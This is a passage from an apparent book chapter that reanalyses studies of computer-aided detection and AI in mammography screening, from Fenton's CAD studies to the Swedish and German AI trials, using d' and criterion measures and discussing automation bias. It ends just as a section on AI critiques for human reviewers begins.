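The early clinical studies used the required reading order. The radiologist recorded a decision, looked at the computer's marks, and then recorded a second decision on the same mammogram. Both conditions therefore had the same women and the same radiologists.

In the best known of these studies, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women in Texas over about a year. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5%. Of the 49 cancers detected, the radiologist alone found 41 and the software marked 40.

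These results look like better discrimination. The marks led to about 150 extra recalls, which turned up eight cancers. That rate, about 5%, was the same as for the recalls the radiologist had made unaided. If the radiologist had only lowered the cutoff for recall, the extra recalls would have come from less suspicious cases, and a smaller share would have turned up cancer.

Calculating d' requires guessing how many cancers both the radiologist and the software missed, because the study did not follow women to find them. If there were six, for a total of 55 cancers, d' rose from about 2.20 to 2.68. Lowering the cutoff without changing d' would have found only one or two extra cancers.

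However, the design favours the aid. The second decision could add detected cancers but not remove any. A radiologist who knows the software will check the images afterwards may read less carefully the first time, and a second look might reveal something even without marks. The comparison measures what the marks add to that first reading, which may be worse than an ordinary reading in a clinic without CAD.

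### More recalls, about the same discrimination

A 2004 study by David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues instead compared readings with CAD to ordinary readings without it, for 24 radiologists in one academic practice. The radiologists read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They recalled patients for further testing after 11.39% of mammograms without CAD and 11.40% with it, and found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it.

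If cancer was equally common in both groups, neither d' nor c changed much. But Gur's team had only about 200 detected cancers in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise. If radiologists find 83% of cancers unaided, this range means they could find anywhere from 74% to 99% with CAD.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a larger study, published in 2007, that also counted missed cancers. The team used 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, and checked registries for any breast cancer diagnosed within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time. The last two columns of the table convert the published rates into d' and c.

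| Fenton's 2007 study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 facilities that never used CAD | 83.7% | 10.8% | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| 7 facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| The same 7 facilities, with CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |

At the seven facilities, almost the only thing that changed was the radiologists' cutoff, as in case A of the earlier worked example. If their d' had stayed at 2.15 while they lowered their cutoff until they recalled 12.8% of healthy women, they would have found 84.4% of cancers. They found 84.0%. Assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide makes little difference. If the curve for women with cancer were 1.4 times as wide, the same change of cutoff would have led them to find 83.4%.

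The false-alarm rate was measured in tens of thousands of healthy women, so its rise is not in doubt. The hit rate with CAD was measured in only 156 women with cancer, and its rise amounts to five or six extra cancers found. A rough 95% interval for the change in d' is −0.3 to +0.3, so an improvement as large as the one in case B (0.5) is unlikely, but a smaller gain or loss is still possible.

The hit rate rose, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20, because a slightly smaller share of the women screened after the software arrived had cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%.

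In 2011, Fenton's team published a follow-up study in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, covering over 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, more than six times as many as in the earlier study. The hit rate did not change, but the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Health Imaging's article on the study reports that the rate fell from 9.3% to 9.1% at facilities that never used CAD, so a general trend towards more recalls does not explain the rise.

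Yee reports that these facilities found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, compared with 3.6 without it. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) shows that this gap disappeared once Fenton's team adjusted for differences in the women and the year of screening, so the lower rate does not by itself suggest that the software made radiologists miss cancers.

After adjustment, CAD multiplied the odds of recall by 1.06 for women with cancer, which was not a statistically significant change, and by 1.15 for women without it. For a radiologist who starts with a hit rate of 83%, this lowers d' by roughly 0.04 and c by roughly 0.05. Both changes are small, and the larger study gives no sign that CAD improved discrimination.

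### Why one measure of accuracy fell so far

The 2007 study became notorious for another conclusion, that CAD made radiologists less accurate. Fenton's team estimated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) at 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. In the simple model, those areas correspond to a d' of 1.98 and 1.60, a large loss. But the before-and-after rates imply almost no loss, with an AUC of 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 after.

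One difference is that the published AUCs compare readings with CAD to all readings without it, rather than comparing the seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. Most of the readings without CAD came from the 36 facilities that never used it. Those facilities discriminated slightly better, with a d' of 2.22 against 2.13, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The statistical adjustment for differences between women, radiologists and facilities does not explain it either. Fenton's team also calculated adjusted odds from the same 332,869 mammograms used for the AUC. CAD multiplied the odds of recall by 1.46 for women with cancer and by 1.47 for women without it. When a reviewer only lowers the cutoff, both odds rise by about the same factor, so these figures again suggest that radiologists lowered their cutoff.

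The remaining difference is that a hit rate depends only on whether the radiologist recalled the woman, while Fenton's team calculated the AUC from the full scale radiologists use to grade mammograms. That scale runs from "negative" to "highly suggestive of cancer" and includes a separate grade for "needs more imaging". CAD may have changed which grades radiologists gave without changing how well they chose whom to recall. For example, a radiologist who sees a mark might choose "needs more imaging" instead of "suspicious".

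The AUC also covers cutoffs that no working radiologist would use, such as recalling half of all healthy women. The researchers had to estimate that part of the curve with a statistical model, which for readings with CAD was based on at most 156 cancers. The before-and-after rates are therefore better evidence about recall decisions. They do not support the claim that CAD made those decisions much less accurate, or that it improved them.

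### Did radiologists need more practice?

Critics of Fenton's 2007 study objected that only seven facilities had used CAD, that they had used it for just 7% of the study's mammograms, and that different radiologists had read with and without it (Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*). The last objection applies mainly to the comparison across all 43 facilities, because Fenton's team found that the women and radiologists at the seven adopting facilities had similar characteristics before and after the change.

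Another objection was that radiologists need time to learn how to use the marks. In an editorial that Imaging Technology News summarizes, the radiologist Ferris Hall criticized Fenton's team for not assessing how long this takes. The team did find that leaving out the first three months of CAD at each facility did not change the results. With those months left out, CAD multiplied the odds of recall by 1.61 both for women with cancer and for women without it. But three months may be too short. On average, the radiologists in the study had read only 821 mammograms with CAD, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008).

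Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, a practice in North Carolina, offered a rebuttal in 2008 based on nine radiologists who had read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD. Until 2003, two radiologists at the practice read every screening mammogram. After that, one radiologist read each mammogram with CAD. Gromet compared the first reader's results from the earlier period with the single reader's results using CAD, across 231,221 mammograms.

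The hit rate was 81.4% for the first reader and 90.4% for the reader with CAD, while the recall rate rose only from 10.2% to 10.6%. d' therefore rose from 2.18 to 2.57, much like case B. The study was retrospective, and the radiologists' skills may have changed over the five years (Diagnostic Imaging, 2008). Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) predicted in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD would become increasingly important if its designers paid attention to some neglected problems.

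The two hit rates in Gromet's study are not directly comparable. In the earlier period, a second reader caught about 0.34 cancers per 1,000 women that the first reader had not, and each counted as a miss for the first reader. The later period had no second reader, so a similar cancer counted as a miss only if it came to light in some other way during follow-up. Otherwise, the woman would be recorded as healthy.

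The number of known cancers fits this explanation. Dividing the detection rates by the hit rates gives about 5.06 known cancers per 1,000 women in the first period and 4.65 in the second. If none of the second reader's extra cancers had been found during follow-up, the first reader's hit rate would have been 87%, not 81%, and the gain in d' would have been 0.15, not 0.39. The true gain may lie between 0.15 and 0.39, if the two periods were otherwise alike.

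Experience may affect how much radiologists benefit from CAD, but it does not guarantee a benefit. Seven of the radiologists in Gur's study had each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms over three years. With CAD, their recall rate fell from 11.62% to 11.05% and their detection rate fell from 3.61 to 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, but neither change was statistically significant.

### When recall did not rise

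The radiologist Michael Linver also objected to Fenton's 2011 study, telling Yee that its data, from 1998 to 2006, were too old to reflect current technology. Both of Fenton's studies had used film mammograms, which clinics had to scan before the software could analyse them. Lehman's team therefore looked only at digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009. Their study, published in 2015, compared 495,818 readings with CAD and 129,807 without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Of these radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD.

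| Lehman's 2015 study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, without CAD | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| All radiologists, with CAD | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| The 107 who did both, without CAD | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| The 107 who did both, with CAD | 83.3% | 9.3% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

In this study, radiologists with CAD did not recall more women. If anything, their criterion was slightly stricter and their discrimination slightly worse. For all radiologists together, a rough 95% interval for the difference in d' runs from −0.23 to +0.08, so the data are consistent with no effect, and any benefit is probably small. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. This answers the objection that radiologists were still learning to use CAD better than Fenton's exclusion of three months does.

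Lehman's team did not establish why recall rose in Fenton's studies but stayed level in their own. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss nearly all the marks. A radiologist who ignores all the marks has the same d' and c with CAD as without it.

The results for the 107 radiologists are more worrying. They found a smaller share of the cancers when they used CAD, a statistically significant difference. The radiologist Wendie Berg had suggested a possible reason to Yee in 2011. CAD was better at marking calcium deposits than subtle masses, and radiologists who knew this might still have grown complacent and stopped pursuing the masses themselves. That would be an omission error and would break the rule against dropping unmarked findings.

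But Lehman's team urged caution about this result, which came from a subgroup. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their readings, so the typical radiologist contributed few unaided ones. Some worked at one site with CAD and another without it, and the sites may have differed in other ways. Fenton took the study as further evidence that CAD brought no real benefit in typical practice. In a comment in MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*, he called on Congress to end Medicare coverage for it.

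### Finding more of one kind of cancer

The mix of cancers radiologists find can change even if their overall hit rate doesn't. CAD software tends to mark calcium deposits, which are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would become invasive, and others would never cause harm.

At the seven facilities in Fenton's 2007 study, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 cases per 1,000 mammograms after they adopted CAD, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant, but DCIS rose significantly as a share of detected cancers, from 28% to 37%. Lehman's team found a similar pattern. Radiologists detected 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.9 without it, but about the same number of invasive cancers.

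The 2011 study found weaker evidence of a rise in DCIS. Yee gives the rates as 0.8 per 1,000 before CAD and 0.9 after, which was not a significant change. But when Fenton and colleagues studied the question again in 2013, using Medicare patients' records, they found that CAD was associated with more DCIS diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reports that, among women without cancer, CAD was also associated with 28% higher odds of a further diagnostic mammogram and 10% higher odds of a biopsy.

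The 2013 study also produced the most favorable result for CAD in Fenton's work. Among women with invasive cancer, those whose clinic used CAD had 27% higher odds of being diagnosed at an early stage. In 2011, the team had found no such advantage. The Medicare patients in the 2013 study were older than many of the women in the other studies, and Fenton's team warned that unmeasured differences between the groups could have affected the result.

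Extra DCIS diagnoses also complicate the calculation of d', because researchers count a woman as having cancer only if a doctor diagnoses it. Suppose 100 women at a clinic have cancers that would be diagnosed within a year with or without CAD, and radiologists find 80 of them. With CAD, the radiologists find the same 80 plus five cases of DCIS that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Those five women would have counted as correct rejections but now count as hits. The hit rate rises from 80% to 81%, or 85 out of 105, although the radiologists are no better at finding the original 100 cancers.

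That is a real improvement only if the five cases needed treatment. If they did, the old hit rate was overstated, because it left out five cancers the radiologists had missed. If they did not, the software led the radiologists to diagnose and probably treat a condition that would have done no harm.

The number of cancers found each year is an even less reliable guide. In a talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago said that CAD could at best help users find cancers earlier, not find more of them. If a clinic screens the same women every year and CAD brings a diagnosis forward by a year, the radiologist finds one more cancer this year and one fewer next year. Detection rises at first, then falls back to roughly the rate at which new cancers appear. CAD could therefore be helping even when the detection rate is flat, as Gur found. Nishikawa considered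 most studies of CAD invalid and said that the well-run ones showed modest rises in both the hit rate and recall.

### What comparisons between clinics cannot settle

In these studies, nobody assigned CAD to clinics at random. The seven facilities that adopted it in Fenton's 2007 study started with lower hit and recall rates than the others. A clinic that worries about missed cancers may buy the software and also urge its radiologists to be more careful. Both rates would then rise, and c would show the same fall, even if nobody looked at the software's marks.

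In Lehman's study, Asian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 34% of the mammograms read without CAD but only 7% of those read with it. The researchers adjusted for race, age and several other factors, but a gap this wide suggests the two groups of clinics served different communities, and the clinics may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The records also don't show how radiologists used the software. Fenton's team knew when a facility had started using CAD, but not whether a radiologist had looked at the marks on a particular mammogram. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies. If this was common, the studies measured the effect of CAD as clinics used it, and radiologists who followed the rules might have done better.

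Random assignment would deal with most of these problems, but cancer is so rare in screening that a trial would have to be very large. Fenton's team estimated that reliably testing CAD's effect on the hit rate would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software. Gromet told Yee that a trial would be ethically difficult if some women's mammograms were read by only one radiologist without CAD, although many American clinics had always read them that way.

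## What reader experiments and screening trials add

Because cancer is rare, researchers can test radiologists on sets of old mammograms with a far higher share of cancers than any clinic would see. They already know which women had cancer, so they can calculate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They can also pick cases that the software got wrong and see how its mistakes affect the radiologists.

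### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

In a British trial, 50 radiologists and other trained film readers judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD. CAD made no significant difference to their hit rate or false-alarm rate. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the set, too few to show how such misses affect readers.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed this up with a harder set of 60 mammograms. Thirty showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty readers from the first trial used CAD on this set and recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers, who worked without CAD and recalled 68%.

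| What the software did | Cancers recalled, without CAD | Cancers recalled, with CAD | Healthy women recalled, without CAD | Healthy women recalled, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% | – | – |
| Put marks only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% | 13% | 8% |
| Made no marks | 46% | 21% | 12% | 6% |

The readers with CAD missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. Based on the paper's average rates, d' fell from 1.55 to 1.33 and c rose from 0.31 to 0.62. The breakdown in the table implies slightly fewer false alarms than those averages, and a fall in d' of only about 0.1. The larger change was therefore in the cutoff. With CAD, these readers demanded more evidence before recalling a woman, which is the opposite of the change Fenton's team found in American clinics.

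Readers had some reason to require stronger evidence of cancer when the software marked nothing, as the contingent criterion model says they should. In each set of 60 mammograms in the first trial, the software had left only one or two cancers without any marks, so an unmarked mammogram usually belonged to a healthy woman. In the new set, though, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. Some readers didn't notice that the software had become worse. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before.

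Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the missing marks could have done harm. Readers may have stopped searching too early, or they may have spotted something odd and then taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The first would lower d' and the second would mostly raise the cutoff, c. On the unmarked mammograms, d' fell from 1.07 to 0.75 and c rose from 0.64 to 1.18, although these estimates come from only nine cancers.

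The two groups of readers may also have differed from the start, because the researchers could not assign them at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, which missing marks can't explain. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the groups was more than half as large on those cancers as on the unmarked ones. Some of the apparent harm may therefore have arisen because the readers with CAD were stricter about which cases to recall.

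### Gains and losses that cancel out

Some of the same researchers later reanalyzed the first trial, in which every reader had judged every mammogram with and without CAD. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) sorted the cancers by difficulty (the share of readers who missed them without CAD) and the readers by their unaided hit rate minus their unaided false-alarm rate. They then estimated how CAD changed the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer.

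CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' hit rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). But it lowered the six best readers' hit rate on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 hardest, so it was least likely to mark the cancers that readers most needed help finding.

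People chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the next time, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six best readers by their unaided results. They doubt this explains the fall in the six readers' hit rate, because the readers who discriminated best did not have significantly higher hit rates. The size of the fall also suggests that it wasn't just luck. Without CAD, the six recalled 40% of the hardest cancers and the others recalled 29%. If the six had merely been lucky, their hit rate should have dropped towards 29%, but with CAD it dropped to about 26%.

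More seriously, the researchers chose the cutoffs separating strong readers from weak ones, and easy cancers from hard ones, after looking at the results. They describe the analysis as exploratory. The analysis also covers only hit rates, so the best readers may have become worse at telling cancers from normal cases, or they may just have been flagging fewer cases overall.

Another early experiment also suggests that doctors miss more unmarked cancers when they use CAD. According to Patient Care, doctors found 82.7% of the visible masses that CAD marked without its help and 83.1% with it, counting cancers diagnosed within a year. They found 37.4% of the unmarked masses without CAD and 30.1% with it.

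### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

CAD only put marks on an image, whereas newer systems often suggest a conclusion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when that conclusion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram and thought it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

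| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits this experiment with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with themselves. But the radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms they would have graded correctly alone. The gap between experienced and inexperienced radiologists could therefore partly reflect a difference in skill. The three groups' similar scores on the other mammograms don't rule this out, since a weak reader can score well by copying correct suggestions. Over-reliance is still the most likely reason for drops as large as these.

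*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. In these cases the AI made inexperienced readers more likely to raise a false alarm, a commission error.

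The reverse happened in a mammography study from the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. When it had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, their median share of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%.

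Both changes suggest that readers raised their cutoff. The tool scores each suspicious region out of 100 and displays those that score at least ten, so a mark with a low score can reassure the reader. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI's marks scored 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it when working alone, and two did with the AI. Eye tracking also showed that readers searched slightly less on the cancers the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. But everyone did the unaided round first, so readers may have become stricter for other reasons.

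### What test sets leave out

Two thirds of the Nottingham cases showed cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in real screening. That matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they would if they raised their cutoff. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard psychologist who studies visual search, applied this to AI in comments to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and AI removes half of the mammograms without removing any that show cancer, only 0.8% of the remaining women have it. Wolfe wondered whether readers would behave as if cancer had become much more common. He has registered a study of how different rules for combining human and AI judgements change d' and the criterion, but does not appear to have published the results yet.

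Telling readers how often the aid is right may not help them choose a better cutoff. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a 2024 experiment by Melina Kunar and colleagues, who briefly trained more than 600 people to spot cancers on simplified mammograms. The aid was right on 33%, 66% or 83% of the images, and the researchers told only some participants which. More accurate aids raised d' and lowered c. Telling people the accuracy lowered both d' and c, and led to more false alarms with the two less accurate aids.

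This result is strange because people who learn that an aid is usually wrong should pay it less attention. Kunar's team describes it as over-reliance on the technology. The participants had no medical training, and radiologists who have used a system for years may respond differently.

### One reader with CAD or two without

European screening programmes usually have two people read every mammogram, so an aid there might replace the second reader. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, with 31,057 women at three English centres. They randomly assigned women to two readers, to one reader with CAD, or to both arrangements. Of every 30 women, 28 were assigned to both, so the main comparison is between two readings of the same images.

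Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, while one reader with CAD found 198 with a rate of 3.1%. Discrimination (d') was 3.10 for two readers and 3.00 for one reader with CAD, and the criterion was almost the same. The increase in recalls with CAD was small but statistically significant.

The trial shows that a single reader with CAD could nearly match two readers, but not how much CAD helped, because no group had a single reader working without it. If one of these readers could already find almost as many cancers as two, CAD may have added little. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that CAD "could improve the rate of detection" for a single reader, but they did not test that directly.

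### The Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest randomised test of current AI, which also compares two ways of reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, with two readers and no AI, or to screening with a commercial AI system called Transpara.

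The AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious places, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to display them at the end of the reading. For roughly the top 1% of mammograms, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

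The AI group had 83 more recalls than the standard group, 76 more detected cancers and only seven more false alarms, although radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists could not have found that many more cancers with so few extra recalls just by lowering their cutoff for recall.

Researchers then waited two years to learn which cancers screening had missed in each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening had detected 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both. These rates give a d' of about 3.04 with AI and 2.82 without it, and a c of about 0.66 and 0.77. The gain in d' has a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.43.

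### How to count the extra cancers

The size of that gain depends on which women the researchers counted as having cancer. They included cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which were found during the next two years. This gave 420 women with cancer in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 50 trials.

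Most of the gap is probably due to AI-supported screening finding cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for more than two years. Similar cancers in the standard group did not count as misses, as with the extra DCIS diagnoses after CAD. The table shows how much this could matter.

| Assumption | Hit rate, standard | Hit rate, AI | d', standard | d', AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the known cancers, as published | 73.8% | 80.5% | 2.82 | 3.04 |
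| Both groups had 420 cancers, 65 of them still hidden in the standard group | 62.4% | 80.5% | 2.50 | 3.04 |
| Only 355 cancers mattered in each group, and the other 65 detections were false alarms | 73.8% | 76.9% | 2.82 | 2.88 |

The last row is the most pessimistic. It relies on the number of interval cancers, which fell from about 93 to 82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second row counts every extra cancer as one that screening should find.

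Evidence about the extra cancers fits the second row better than the last, but it is mixed. Hernström and colleagues counted 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, and 23 more non-invasive ones, nearly all DCIS. The lowest grade of DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not become more common. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the standard group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because fewer advanced cancers should turn up then if AI found dangerous ones early.

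### The German study

A much larger German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The researchers did not assign women at random. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose whether to use viewing software with AI for that mammogram. If either did, the woman was in the AI group.

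After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. If cancer was equally common in both groups, more cancers found and fewer false alarms imply better discrimination, whatever the number of missed cancers. For example, if eight in every 1,000 women had cancer, d' would be 2.85 with AI and 2.40 without it.

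But the favourable recall rate depends on the adjustment. Before it, radiologists recalled 44.5 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.4 without, and a slightly smaller share of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. Some adjustment was necessary because radiologists differed in how often they used the AI and used it more for mammograms that looked normal. Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and the adjusted results correctly showed almost none. The Swedish trial is still better evidence because it did not need such corrections.

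Ductal carcinoma in situ made up more than half of the increase in cancers detected in Germany. Its adjusted detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. As with older computer-aided detection, some of the extra cases might never have caused harm.

One feature of the German software, the "safety net", makes it possible to follow individual decisions. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed where to look. This happened for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group, so radiologists could evidently pick out many of the good alerts. The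 other radiologist might have spotted some of the 204 cancers anyway, so not all of them were necessarily extra detections.

The second feature tagged more than half of mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged mammograms.

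At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 such cancers instead of 20. Readers may have searched less carefully when the software indicated that nothing was there, as in Alberdi's experiment. But the numbers are small, and the two sets of mammograms may have differed. A loss of 16 cancers would also be small compared with the 204 found after alerts.

### What changed after CAD

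The software has become more accurate, though studies disagree about how it compares with radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI alone had a hit rate of 54.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 43.7% and 4.8% for the first human reader. That gives a d' of 1.68 for the AI and 1.51 for the human reader. The hit rates are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

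An American study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025) found the opposite. Radiologists had a hit rate of 88.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, which gives a d' of 2.70. When only "elevated risk" results counted as flags, the AI had a hit rate of 74.4% and a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, for a d' of 1.75. Counting its intermediate results as well raised its hit rate to 94.0%, but it would have recalled 41.8% of women. Its d' would have barely changed, at about 1.77, because counting more results as flags only moves the cutoff.

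Part of the disagreement may come from the length of follow-up. The American researchers counted cancers diagnosed within one year of screening. A cancer that the radiologist found was almost certain to be counted, but one flagged by the AI alone was counted only if it was diagnosed within that year, which favours the radiologists. The longer British follow-up allowed more time for the AI's early finds to be diagnosed as cancer.

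Current systems also interrupt people less. The CAD software in Alberdi's experiments averaged about two marks per case, and in ordinary screening nearly all such marks were wrong. In Germany, a visible alert appeared for fewer than one in 100 women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists can reasonably take each alert seriously.

Finally, designers have changed when the help appears. Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) describes an early study of a system that hid its marks and scores until a reader asked about a particular spot. Readers detected cancerous masses better this way than with ordinary CAD prompts. The Swedish and German systems also hide their marks or alerts until the radiologist has looked at the images. But they show risk scores or "normal" tags beforehand, which can still influence how carefully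 the radiologist looks.

### A better system or better readers?

The Swedish trial randomly assigned women to two ways of organising screening, and the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. The higher d' in the trial therefore measures team discrimination, which is how well the AI, radiologists and rules discriminate together, not the radiologists alone.

The AI could have improved the result in several other ways. It determined which mammograms got a second reader. It also supplied a risk score, which the designers hoped would lead radiologists to recall fewer low-risk women and more high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", and it is the contingent criterion strategy in practice. The rule for the top 1% went further and specified where radiologists should put their cutoff. They recalled only 39% of the women in that group, so they did not follow the AI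 blindly.

Such effects could explain the whole gain. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximate formula, an aid with a d' of about 1.6 could raise a team's d' from 2.82 to 3.04 if the team used it well and the errors were independent, even if no radiologist saw anything new. The AI might need to be somewhat better than that, because most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

In the German study, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. For more than half of the women, then, the radiologists found very few additional cancers and raised many false alarms.

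There is less evidence about individual readers. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without. The radiologists were more accurate with AI, but the experiment found no evidence that it changed their average hit rate or false-alarm rate. Presumably, AI improved their ratings of how suspicious each case was more than their decisions about whom to recall. Eye tracking suggested that they devoted more of their attention to suspicious areas with AI, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the study.

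More attention to the right places could mean that the radiologists got better at reading the images themselves. But they could see the AI's assessment when they gave their ratings. A radiologist who moved each rating a little towards the AI's would also become more accurate, even without seeing anything more in the image.

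## Experiments that give reviewers AI critiques of summaries and code

A flaw in a summary or a program may never be discovered, unlike a cancer that a radiologist misses, which usually shows up later and can then be counted. Researchers who test AI critiques therefore need another way to know which work is flawed. The main experiments, from 2022 and 2024, relied largely on flaws that people had planted. When a reviewer reports a planted flaw, the researchers know the objection is right, but they still don't know how often reviewers object to work that has no flaws.

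### Eight critiques with every summary

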